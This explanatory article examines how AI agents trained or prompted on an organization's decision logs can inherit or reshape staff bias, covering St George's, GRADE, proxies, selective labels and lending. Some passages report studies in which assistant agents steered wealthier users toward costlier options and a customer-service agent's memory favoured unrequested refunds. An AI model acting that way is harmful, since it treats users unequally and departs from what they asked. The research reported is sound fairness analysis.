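# How AI agents that learn from an organization's past decisions take on its bias

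## What does it mean for an agent to learn from past decisions?

An AI agent is a system that makes decisions or takes actions for an organization, often in several steps and with access to the organization's records and tools. The banks, employers and retailers that build such agents usually have a decision log, which records past cases, what staff could see in each and what they decided. An agent can learn from that log which loans staff approved, which applicants they interviewed and which customers they refunded, and then handle new cases the same way. If staff treated comparable people unequally, the agent can learn that pattern too.

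The problem is older than today's agents. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean and an admissions assessor at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, set out to automate the first reading of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened candidates and wrote a program to mimic them, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He kept adjusting it until, by 1979, it agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection, according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). This stage mattered most to applicants, because only about a quarter of them reached an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed got an offer.

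The program lowered the chances of women and of people with non-European names, whatever their academic record. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and three points, on average, for being a woman. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. In December 1986, two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination.

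Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes how he found out. He walked past an office where an administrator was entering applications, and asked him to mark the current applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, enough for an interview. He then asked him to change the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. High scores evidently counted against the applicant, the reverse of the scale in IEEE Spectrum's account, but the 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. Collier had improvised what researchers now call a counterfactual test, which runs the same case twice and changes only the signs of group membership.

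Franglen fitted the program's penalties by hand, without an algorithm to estimate them from data, so St George's is not a case of machine learning, though people often cite it as one. But as in machine learning, he judged the program by how closely its decisions matched the staff's. By that measure it did well, and *A Blot on the Profession* describes it as "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system".

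Agreement with staff was also a poor way to detect bias. If the panel would have turned down the same 60 people, each of those refusals counted as a success for the program. If Franglen had removed the penalties, the program would have disagreed with the panel about those 60 and perhaps about 60 others who lost their interviews to make room, or at most 6% of the files. The fairer program would therefore have scored slightly worse on agreement with staff.

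A system at the University of Texas at Austin used machine learning to do what Franglen had done by hand. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained a logistic regression on 1,467 past applications to the computer science PhD program, each labeled admitted or rejected. A logistic regression is a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of facts about a case into a probability, here the probability that the committee would admit a new applicant. Faculty used this estimate to decide which files needed a full reading, but still made every final decision themselves. In 2013 the model's predictions matched 87.1% of the committee's decisions. Rejecting every applicant would have matched 84.4%, so the model's result is less impressive than its closeness to the St George's figure suggests.

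When the researchers supplied gender, ethnicity and national origin, the model gave them zero weight. This means only that these attributes added nothing once the model had the other information, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for Waters and Miikkulainen's conclusion that the department admitted people on academic merit. One of the most heavily weighted items in that other information was the past admission record of the applicant's last school, which may itself be a proxy (a permitted piece of information that partly reveals group membership). The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, and its statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, cites the potential to encode bias. One critic told Inside Higher Ed that the people who code such systems build their own biases into them. That criticism fits St George's better than Texas, where the GRADE researchers supplied a list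 of "elite" and "good" schools drawn from a survey of faculty, but the weights came from the committee's own decisions.

### Behavior cloning

The technical name for this kind of imitation is behavior cloning: training a policy to predict the action that people took in each recorded case, so that it acts as they did. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what the agent sees about a case to what it does. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on scheduling problems, gives the objective in its standard form, as a loss to minimize. Turned around, it asks for the policy settings θ that maximize

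$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here N is the number of cases in the log, s is what the policy sees of a case, a is the recorded action, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. Training raises the average logarithm of this probability. If an officer refused a loan, the case contributes −0.11 when the policy gave refusal a probability of 0.9, but −2.30 when it gave only 0.1. In the second case, training adjusts the policy's settings strongly towards refusing similar cases.

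When n cases look identical to the policy and staff approved k of them, approving each with probability p contributes k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. This contribution is largest when p = k/n. So if staff approved 70 of 100 such cases, the best clone approves with probability 0.7, regardless of whether the 70 deserved approval or the 30 deserved refusal.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behavior cloning assumes the expert it copies acts optimally. This is a tolerable simplification in *LM-GRASP*, because the "expert" is a search procedure and each demonstration is a solution that the procedure could not improve by small changes. A loan officer's decisions, however, enter the log without any such check.

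What a policy learns depends on the labels it trains on. Suppose an officer approves one loan application and refuses another, and the first borrower later defaults. Decision labels record what staff decided, so the two applications are labeled "approved" and "refused". Outcome labels record what happened afterwards, so the first is labeled "not repaid" and the second has no label, because the refused applicant had no loan to repay. Outcomes known only for the people whom past staff accepted are called selective labels, and they cause separate problems. Approving the loan that defaulted counts as correct when a policy is trained on decision labels, because the officer approved it too, but as a mistake when it is trained on outcome labels.

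Researchers sometimes treat matching past decisions as the same thing as making correct ones. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model on real US mortgage applications from the public HMDA data, which record whether the lender approved or denied each one. They call the lenders' decisions the "ground truth" and a match with them "decision correctness". Training raised the model's F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, from 0.723 to 0.897. The model therefore agreed more closely with the lenders, but approve-or-deny labels can't establish whether the lenders were right.

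### Four routes to imitation

An agent today usually starts from a language model that already has general abilities. An organization can use its past decisions to guide that model in several ways, only some of which involve training.

The most direct way to learn from past decisions is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on the organization's own cases. An agent's action is often a piece of text, such as a reply to a customer or a command to a database. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to apply the cloning objective to such actions. The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words or word fragments, each given the ones before. For cases that run over many steps, *Agentic Proposing* (2026) applies the same loss to whole sequences of observations and actions, including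 tool calls, and describes this fine-tuning as behavioral cloning. The demonstrations in that paper came from another model, and the researchers kept only those whose final product passed a verifier. An organization using logs of staff decisions would need some equivalent filter, and it is not obvious what that would be.

Staff records can fall short as training material, as a study of customer support shows. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, built an agent that now answers live questions about a company's referral program. They checked 2,760 historical replies by human operators, claim by claim, against the documents and customer records that the agent could consult. About a quarter of the 8,680 factual claims lacked full support, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question. Many of the unsupported claims may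 well have been true, since about half concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete on the agent's side. But an agent that copied such replies would learn to make claims it could not check.

The team had a model rewrite the operators' replies to contain only supported claims, then fine-tuned an agent on them. That agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for an agent trained on a stronger model's filtered demonstrations. The team then switched to the stronger model's demonstrations for fine-tuning and kept the operators' verified claims as a target for later training. Checking each claim is a careful way to treat staff records, but it would miss a reply that is accurate yet offers one customer less than another got for the same complaint.

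An organization can also put past cases into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts, without changing the model's weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tests this with a customer service agent. The researchers told the agent that an interaction succeeded if the customer's satisfaction score reached 90, and gave it a memory containing the past success rate of each action and detailed logs of earlier interactions. Refunds had very high success rates in the memory, 99.5% in one entry, but the customer in the example had asked only about the exchange policy. Whoever assembles such a memory chooses what evidence the agent has, and here the logs favored refunds whether or not anyone had requested one.

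Retrieval automates the choice of examples. The organization stores past decisions, and software looks up the most similar ones for each new case. Vendors sell this as a benefit. Stegeman, writing for the graph database company Neo4j, defines a decision trace in *What are decision traces in a context graph?* as a structured record of what an agent decided, the reasons it logged, the tools it called and the result. A context graph stores those traces and links them to conversations and company facts, so that an agent can search them. In his running example, a support agent has approved a refund. When another request arrives with matching details, the agent looks up that decision as a precedent and "provides the same answer". His sample code fetches three such precedents at a time.

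This is marketing, so it shows what is on offer, not how many organizations use it or how well it works. The traces Stegeman describes are mostly the agent's own, and humans help decide which should serve as precedents. Staff bias enters such a store if the organization loads staff decisions into it, or if the agent had already learned from staff when it recorded its first traces. Errors can then spread through the agent's memory. Consistency is a virtue in handling refunds, but the agent is consistent with whichever cases its search returns. If the search tends to match customers with earlier customers of the same group, two people with the same complaint can get different answers, each consistent with the cases retrieved for that person.

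The remaining route is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that scored better. If the score measures agreement with staff, the model learns to imitate them even though it is never trained to reproduce their actions as text. Cheng and colleagues do this with mortgages, rewarding the model when it correctly predicts whether the lender approved or denied the application. LinkedIn researchers have published a more elaborate version for recruiters.

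Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure Inference as Memory*, want a hiring assistant to work out which of a recruiter's stated requirements are firm. A recruiter may ask for someone in Seattle and then happily contact a candidate in Austin. Their system learns a procedure, a short set of written instructions for interpreting a recruiter's past behavior, and scores each procedure as follows:

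$$R(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{d} m_{t,d}, \qquad m_{t,d} = 1 \text{ if } g(\hat{q}_t, x_d) = a_d, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The formula gives the share of the recruiter's decisions that a procedure P predicts correctly. At each moment t when the assistant consults its memory, a language model with fixed weights reads P and the evidence so far and infers the recruiter's priorities, written q̂. These label each of five requirements (workplace type, location, skills, seniority and visa sponsorship) as high priority, low priority or unknown. A simple fixed rule, g, then predicts that the recruiter will archive a candidate whose profile x violates any high-priority requirement and move any other candidate forward. The term m is 1 if this prediction matches a, the recruiter's actual decision, and 0 if it does not. The double sum counts the matches across each batch of decisions d between one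 consultation and the next, and N is the total number of decisions. A procedure that predicts 37 of 40 decisions correctly scores 0.925.

During training, the model writes four procedures for each prompt, and each one's reward is compared with the average of the four. If they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two about the same. Bodigutla and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't change any weights. A language model drafts a procedure, is given its agreement score and the stretches where the procedure did badly, and revises it twice. So even without reinforcement learning, a model that rewrites its own instructions to raise the same score is pulled towards agreement.

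All the hiring data in the study are simulated, with 30 artificial recruiters who each run five hiring projects and make decisions by programmed rules. The simulated candidates have no demographic attributes, and the paper, including its appendices, contains no test of fairness. It therefore provides evidence about how an agent can learn from recruiters' decisions, but not about whether such an agent would pick up a recruiter's bias.

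One of its appendices describes a learned procedure that reached an agreement of 0.931 while misreading the recruiter. The procedure correctly treated location as flexible, but it took the recruiter's changes to the visa and seniority requirements as a sign that those had loosened, when both remained strict in the simulation. In the events listed for that example, the recruiter archived 27 candidates and moved at most six forward, so a rule that archived everybody would have matched at least four in five of those decisions. An organization that looked only at the score could not tell whether the procedure had understood the recruiter.

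The design also limits which biases the agent could take on. Within any one batch of decisions, the rule g applies the same priorities to every candidate, so it cannot enforce the location requirement for one person and waive it for the next. Being strict about visa sponsorship would still affect some nationalities more than others, but that is a different sort of inequality from the one at St George's.

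### Unequal treatment and unequal results

At St George's, the same application fared worse with a different name on it, which is unequal treatment of comparable cases. A lender that requires every applicant to earn $50,000 treats them all alike, but the rule produces unequal results if fewer people in one group earn that much. British law already made a similar distinction. In a written parliamentary answer in February 1988, the government warned institutions against allowing "either direct or indirect discrimination" (Hansard, 1988). Direct discrimination is, broadly, treating someone worse on racial grounds. Indirect discrimination is applying the same condition to everyone when one group is less able to meet it and the institution cannot justify it.

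Each kind of inequality has its own measure. The treatment gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often two groups with comparable cases get the favorable decision. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. It does not adjust for differences between the groups' cases, and US guidance treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. The two measures can give opposite results, as an example with two invented lenders shows. Each lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B.

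| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: strong and weak files | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 |
| Group B: strong and weak files | 300 and 700 | 500 and 500 |
| Group A: approval of strong and weak files | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Group B: approval of strong and weak files | 80% and 20% | 73% and 13% |
| Overall approval, A and B | 50% and 38% | 50% and 43% |
| Treatment gap | 0 points | 7 points |
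| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Lender 1 falls below the warning line even though it treats similar files the same way, while Lender 2 passes despite turning down 70 people in group B whom it would have approved had they been in group A. The ratio also depends on the lender's overall approval rate. A gap of seven percentage points gives a ratio of 0.86 when the approval rates are 50% and 43%, but 0.3 when they are 10% and 3%.

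St George's itself shows how misleading totals can be. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson note that St George's had a better record on race than most medical schools in the city, which they found more worrying than reassuring because of what it might imply about the others. They also point out that a school's share of minority students means little without the share among its applicants, which nobody could obtain at the time.

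To measure a treatment gap, an analyst has to decide which cases are comparable. If staff saw a poor credit history that the analyst leaves out, the gap will look larger than it was. If the analyst adjusts for something that staff themselves scored unfairly, such as an interviewer's rating, the adjustment hides part of the unequal treatment. A decision log is most useful when it records what staff could see at the time, but many logs contain little more than the decision.

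## How does uneven treatment in the records get into the agent?

A clone that has perfectly learned its log reproduces P(a | s), the probability that staff took action a when the agent's view of the case is s. If s includes the customer's group and staff refunded one group more often, a clone that does its training task correctly will also refund that group more often. As at St George's, treating the groups alike would lower agreement with staff, so further training would bring the difference back, and more data of the same kind would only make the copy more exact.

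The gap can also get through when the agent cannot see the group. Suppose a retailer's customers fall into two equally large groups, A and B, with identical refund cases. Staff grant 70% of A's requests and 40% of B's, a treatment gap of 30 points. In group A, 80% of customers live in postcode N and the rest in postcode S. In group B, only 20% live in N. An agent that sees the postcode and nothing else about the customer learns the average refund rate in each place:

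$$\text{N: } 0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 40 = 64\% \qquad \text{S: } 0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 40 = 46\%$$

If it then grants refunds at those rates, without applying a cut-off, the two groups fare as follows:

$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 64 + 0.2 \times 46 = 60.4\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 64 + 0.8 \times 46 = 49.6\%$$

The gap has fallen from 30 points to 10.8. The overall refund rate is still 55%, so a manager who watched only the total would notice no change. Neighbors from different groups now have the same chance of a refund, but some group B customers now have a better chance than some group A customers. A group A customer who lives in S has gone from a 70% chance to 46%, while a group B customer who lives in N has gone from 40% to 64%.

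The difference in where the groups live enters the calculation twice. Members of A are 60 points more likely than members of B to live in N, so the agent learns rates for the two postcodes that differ by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. When it applies those rates, the same 60-point difference leaves a gap of 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 points. The general rule, for an agent that grants at the rates it has learned and staff whose rates depend only on group, is

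$$\text{agent's gap} = \text{staff's gap} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q(s))}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

where G is 1 for a member of A and 0 for a member of B, and q(s) is the probability that a customer who looks like s belongs to A. The fraction measures how well the agent's inputs predict group membership, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Here it is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If 95% of A and 5% of B lived in N, it would be 0.81, and 24.3 of the 30 points would survive. What matters is how much all the inputs reveal together, so several weak proxies can do the work of one strong one.

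### Why hiding the attribute fails

Text can reveal more than a postcode does. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted every explicit mention of a patient's race from nursing notes from two large hospitals, in Boston and New York. Models trained on the remaining text could still tell Black patients from white ones. Their AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white one, was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Guessing would score 0.5. Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, but others were habits of writing. Among married women in Boston, for example, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of the white patients and 50% of the Black ones. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the Boston AUC fell only to 0.73.

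People who read the same notes could not see this. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the notes to each of 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses. A reviewer asked to confirm that an organization's files no longer reveal race may therefore honestly but wrongly say that they don't.

The researchers then ran an experiment similar to the postcode example. They took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults, randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment, and simulated staff who treated eligible white patients more often than eligible Black ones. They trained a logistic regression to predict these decisions from the condition and the redacted notes. A 30-point gap in the training decisions became a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations, and a 10-point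 gap became one of 3 points. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the model could not predict race perfectly, which is also why it shrinks in the postcode example. Because the decisions were simulated, the experiment shows that bias can reach a model through redacted notes, but not how much does so in any real hospital.

Job applications can also reveal ethnicity and gender, even without names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups, but no names. The language models they tested inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with scores of at least 0.911. In further tests, one model inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. Its F1 score for gender rose from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774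 when activities were added, 0.861 when volunteering was added as well, and 0.980 when hobbies were also included.

Models can often infer ethnicity from a résumé even when the languages listed give no clue. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never measured what the other clues could reveal alone. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this by giving all 620 of its Australian résumés the same language entry and varying only a passage about community involvement and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the passage was explicit, but with the faintest clues accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model. Language models that applicants use to write their résumés can also add clues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found that German résumés written by language models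 for male and female names, with the same qualifications, still revealed gender after anonymization.

A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it when making decisions. When Chen and Xiao asked their models to score the résumés, any common effect of minority background was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Tan and colleagues found differences in outcomes, mostly in favor of Chinese and Caucasian men. But neither team trained its models on an organization's decisions. Training on a biased log pushes a model to use any clues to that background that help it predict what staff did. A reassuring result from an off-the-shelf model is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave after fine-tuning.

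In *Et Tu, Brute*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with such clues when nobody has trained them to discriminate. In 325,000 experiments, 13 models acted as personal assistants and recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programs to 32 synthetic users. The users made identical requests and the agents chose from identical lists, yet eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap on flights reached $198 for Claude Opus 4.8. Personal taste cannot explain all of this, because even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones.

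Agents still produced a flight gap when they could read only the user's emails and had no field that stated the user's wealth. The gap averaged about a third of what it was when they had direct access to the profile. Masking fields in the profile itself had mixed results. Blocking the employment field widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, but as long as the agent had no inbox to read, blocking the financial field largely removed the flight gaps, which fell from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17.

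Priyanshu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that masking individual attributes is insufficient. That is probably right for real customers, but their profile experiment could not show it. The 32 users covered every combination of five two-valued attributes, so an executive was as likely to be in financial trouble as an hourly worker. Once the financial field was masked, the agent could not infer it from the rest of the profile. In a real population, jobs and neighborhoods correlate with wealth, so masking one field would remove less of the gap. The study also did not use a decision log, so it is evidence that agents infer and act on personal traits, but not that they inherit bias from staff.

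### What the log leaves out

In the examples so far, the agent has had too much information about the customer's group, but it can also have too little about the case. Suppose the retailer's staff are now fair, and refund every customer who shows them a photograph of the damage and nobody else. Photographs come with 70% of group A's claims and 40% of group B's, and within each group the share doesn't depend on postcode. If nobody saves the photographs, the log is identical to the one in the earlier example, so the agent again learns refund rates of 64% for N and 46% for S. Among customers who have a photograph, it now refunds 60.4% of group A and 49.6% of group B, although staff would have refunded them all.

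The same log could therefore result from an agent that reduced a 30-point treatment gap to 10.8 points or from one that created a 10.8-point gap where staff had none. No analysis of the log alone can determine which happened, because the log does not contain the necessary information.

Researchers on imitation learning call such a fact an unobserved confounder when it influences both the action and the result. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones filming traffic from above. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind is watching. In the paper's numerical version, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the driver always picks the action that earns a reward of 1. Without the tail light in the data, the driver seems to choose each action half the time,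 whatever the traffic. A perfect clone also chooses each action half the time, but it does so without responding to the tail light, so it earns only 0.5 on average.

Zhang and colleagues also prove when imitation can succeed. Behavior cloning works if the imitator sees everything that directly shaped the expert's choice and no hidden factor influences both that choice and something else. More generally, the imitator must see enough to account for every connection between the action and the result other than the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect the reward, cloning from speed and position would work.

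These theorems measure success against the expert's own performance. Suppose staff at the retailer refuse some callers a refund because of their accent, which has no bearing on whether the refund was deserved. In theory, the clone can still match the staff's results on average without information about accents, and those results include the wrongful refusals. The theorems don't address which callers are wrongly refused.

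Some influences on a decision are invisible to staff as well. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline pricing. Staff set profit margins knowing about seasons and events that the data omit, but the final price also moves with operating costs that they did not know at the time. They write the recorded action as

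$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t$$

where π_E is the expert's policy, s the recorded facts, u° what only the expert saw, and u^ε the noise that nobody saw. A naive clone learns the sum. When the noise is related to the recorded history, the clone mistakes part of it for the expert's intention. At a retailer, an outage in the payment system might cause a run of refusals on a day when most claims came from postcode S, and the clone would learn to refuse S more often.

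Shao and colleagues separate the two by using older history, from before the current noise began, to estimate what the expert meant to do. Their method requires the noise to be added to the action and to fade within a known number of steps, so it suits a price better than a yes-or-no decision. Their imitator also uses the recorded history to infer some of what only the expert saw. For a customer service agent, a longer history that helps to infer these facts may also reveal the customer's group.

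Unwritten exceptions are a common source of missing facts. A retailer's rules may bar refunds after 30 days while supervisors quietly waive the limit for customers they consider loyal. The log then shows that staff paid some late claims and refused others, but not why. A clone learns how often staff waived the limit for each kind of customer it can distinguish. If supervisors were quicker to consider members of A loyal, the agent will keep favoring them, and nobody could discover this by reading the rules.

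An organization can sometimes check whether its staff know something useful that is missing from the records. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test for this and applies it to emergency physicians, to see whether they use valuable information that a standard risk score for patients with gastrointestinal bleeding does not contain. Such a test requires data on how cases turned out. It also detects only expertise, so it would miss an unrecorded habit that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as disliking an accent.

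Staff may also turn people away before any record exists. Suppose 100 customers in each group have the same complaint, and staff talk 40 of those in group B out of filing a claim. Staff then grant 70% of the claims filed by each group. The approval rates in the log are equal, although 70 customers in group A and only 42 in group B got their money. An agent trained to imitate the logged decisions has no gap to learn. That helps group B if the agent handles customers from first contact, but not if staff still decide who gets to file.

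Police records omit the people whom officers saw but did not investigate, as Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, estimates of bias from those records are wrong even for the people who are in them. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* uses differences between officers in Chicago and Seattle to estimate who is missing from the records. Black civilians made up 56% of the people arrested but about 49% of those whom officers might have arrested, and correcting for this doubled the measured disparity in the use of force.

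### When training on outcomes reverses the bias

An organization might train on outcome labels to avoid copying its staff, but these labels are selective because staff decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. This problem is not limited to lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court cannot learn whether a defendant it detained would have appeared for trial. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the obvious response, training only on the people staff accepted, a naive solution.

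Many people expect a model trained this way to inherit the staff's bias too. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that it can do the opposite. Their main example is police searches, but they extend the result to hiring and lending, and a loan officer makes the steps easier to follow. The officer sees the recorded facts X, the applicant's group R, and some unrecorded information U, such as an impression from the interview. From these the officer estimates the probability of repayment, Y, and approves the loan if

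$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \geq c + \tau R$$

Here c is the bar that everyone has to clear, R is 1 for the disfavored group and 0 for the other, and τ is how much higher the officer sets the bar for the disfavored group. A larger τ means a more biased officer. The officer judges everyone's prospects accurately but holds one group to a higher standard, which economists call taste-based discrimination.

Now take applicants whose recorded facts are identical. Suppose that in both groups the interview sorts them into four equal classes, with repayment probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. The average is 75% in each group. With a bar of 65%, the officer approves the top three classes. If the officer sets a bar of 75% for group B, only the top two get loans. What a model learns from the resulting records depends on its training target:

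| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B, same bar | Group B, higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, among all applicants | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Repayment, among approved applicants | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Approval and repayment, among all applicants | 60% | 60% | 42.5% |

A model trained on the officer's decisions learns the bias against B, because the officer's higher bar lowers B's approval rate. A model trained on repayment favors B instead. Members of B had to make a stronger impression in the interview to be approved, so those who were approved repaid more often, but the data doesn't include those impressions. The model therefore predicts the same high repayment rate for everyone in B with the same file, and a lender that required a predicted rate of 82% would approve applicants from B and refuse those from A. If the lender counts every refused applicant as someone who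 did not repay, the model is again biased against B.

Rambachan and Roth prove the reversal in general by splitting the prediction for the approved applicants into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid X=x, R=r, \text{approved}] = \mu_{x,r} + E[U^* \mid U^* \geq T]$$

The first part, μ, is the average repayment rate of all applicants in the group with those recorded facts. In the second part, U* is how much an applicant's unrecorded information raises or lowers that rate, and T is the minimum U* needed for approval. A more biased officer raises T for the disfavored group, so the average U* among its approved applicants rises or stays the same. In the example, the sum is 75 + 5 for group A and 75 + 10 for group B.

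"Reversal" here refers to a comparison between more biased and less biased staff. The disfavored group may not end up ahead, and the resulting treatment may still be unfair. The model is also no more accurate, because 85% is further than 80% from group B's true rate of 75%. The error just happens to favor the people the officer disfavored.

Rambachan and Roth illustrate the result with New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for each stop as the unrecorded information and deleted some searches from the data to imitate police with different degrees of bias. As the simulated police became more biased against African Americans, a model trained on whether a search found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained on the search decisions placed more there.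 The simulation uses real people's characteristics, but the researchers built in the kind of bias the theorem assumes, so it cannot show that actual police discriminate that way.

Several of the theorem's conditions are doubtful in practice, including the assumption that staff judge applicants accurately and only set a higher bar for one group. Suppose the officer in the example applies the 65% bar to everyone but then rejects, at random, one in three of the B applicants who pass it. Group B's approval rate is again 50%, but its approved members repay at 80%, the same as A's. The bias against B is as large as before, but the reversal disappears. Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgments that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions. Random error alone does not undo their result, provided the error is unrelated to the applicant's prospects and its distribution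 meets a technical condition.

The reversal also depends on staff having useful information that the model lacks. If the log recorded everything the officer knew, refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same file, and the officer's bar would not distort the prediction. Organizations narrow this gap and weaken the reversal as they give agents access to emails, call transcripts and interview notes, but this does not solve the problem of selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the model has all the information staff used. If staff always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the model has no approved applicants of that kind to learn from.

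Removing the group from the model's inputs makes the direction of the effect uncertain. If other inputs reveal the group perfectly, the reversal still happens. If they reveal it only partly, the benefit can go to the wrong group. Suppose most of group B lives in postcode S, but the borderline B applicants whom the officer rejects under the higher bar live in N. Their exclusion raises the average repayment rate of approved applicants in N, most of whom belong to A, so a model given only the postcode predicts higher repayment for applicants from N, which mainly benefits A.

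The theory also assumes that the outcome is recorded without bias. Records of loan repayment come fairly close to meeting that assumption, but a manager's ratings of employees do not, because a manager who was reluctant to hire someone may also underrate that person's work. Rearrest, a common outcome in bail models, depends partly on whom the police choose to watch.

An algorithm trained on outcomes can still leave a substantial racial gap in its recommendations, as evidence from bail decisions shows. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) studied 595,186 New York City cases. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, using only defendants whom judges had released and leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. To estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants, they used the nearly random assignment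 of cases to 268 judges, some much more lenient than others, to project what would have happened under a judge who released everyone. When the algorithm was set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

This doesn't refute Rambachan and Roth, since the gap might have been larger if the judges had been less biased. But any reversal was too weak to cancel the other sources of inequality. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace those sources to the algorithm's inputs. Black defendants were significantly more likely to have a prior felony conviction, which raises a risk score, than other defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Each input adds to the gap in scores by the difference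 between the groups on that input, at equal misconduct potential, multiplied by the weight the algorithm gives it. Together the inputs made conventional risk scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull note that earlier bias by police and prosecutors could produce such differences. In that case, past decisions enter the model as facts about the person, even when the model isn't trained to predict those decisions.

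An agent can inherit bias from decision labels under far fewer assumptions than reversal requires. The officer who rejects one in three qualified B applicants at random produces no reversal, but a clone that sees each applicant's group still learns to approve 75% of A applicants and 50% of B applicants. It also isn't always possible to replace the decision label with an outcome. Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, but a company that pays a refund seldom learns whether the customer deserved it, so the staff's decision may be the only label available for training a customer support agent.

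## What does the evidence from lending show?

Lenders record which applicants their staff approved and which of those borrowers later repaid. Researchers have used these records to measure bias in loan officers' decisions and in automated lending systems. They know much less about models trained on loan officers' decisions. The clearest public account of such a model comes from a state investigation of a student loan company.

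### Earnest Operations

Earnest Operations makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it made lending decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The details are in the settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

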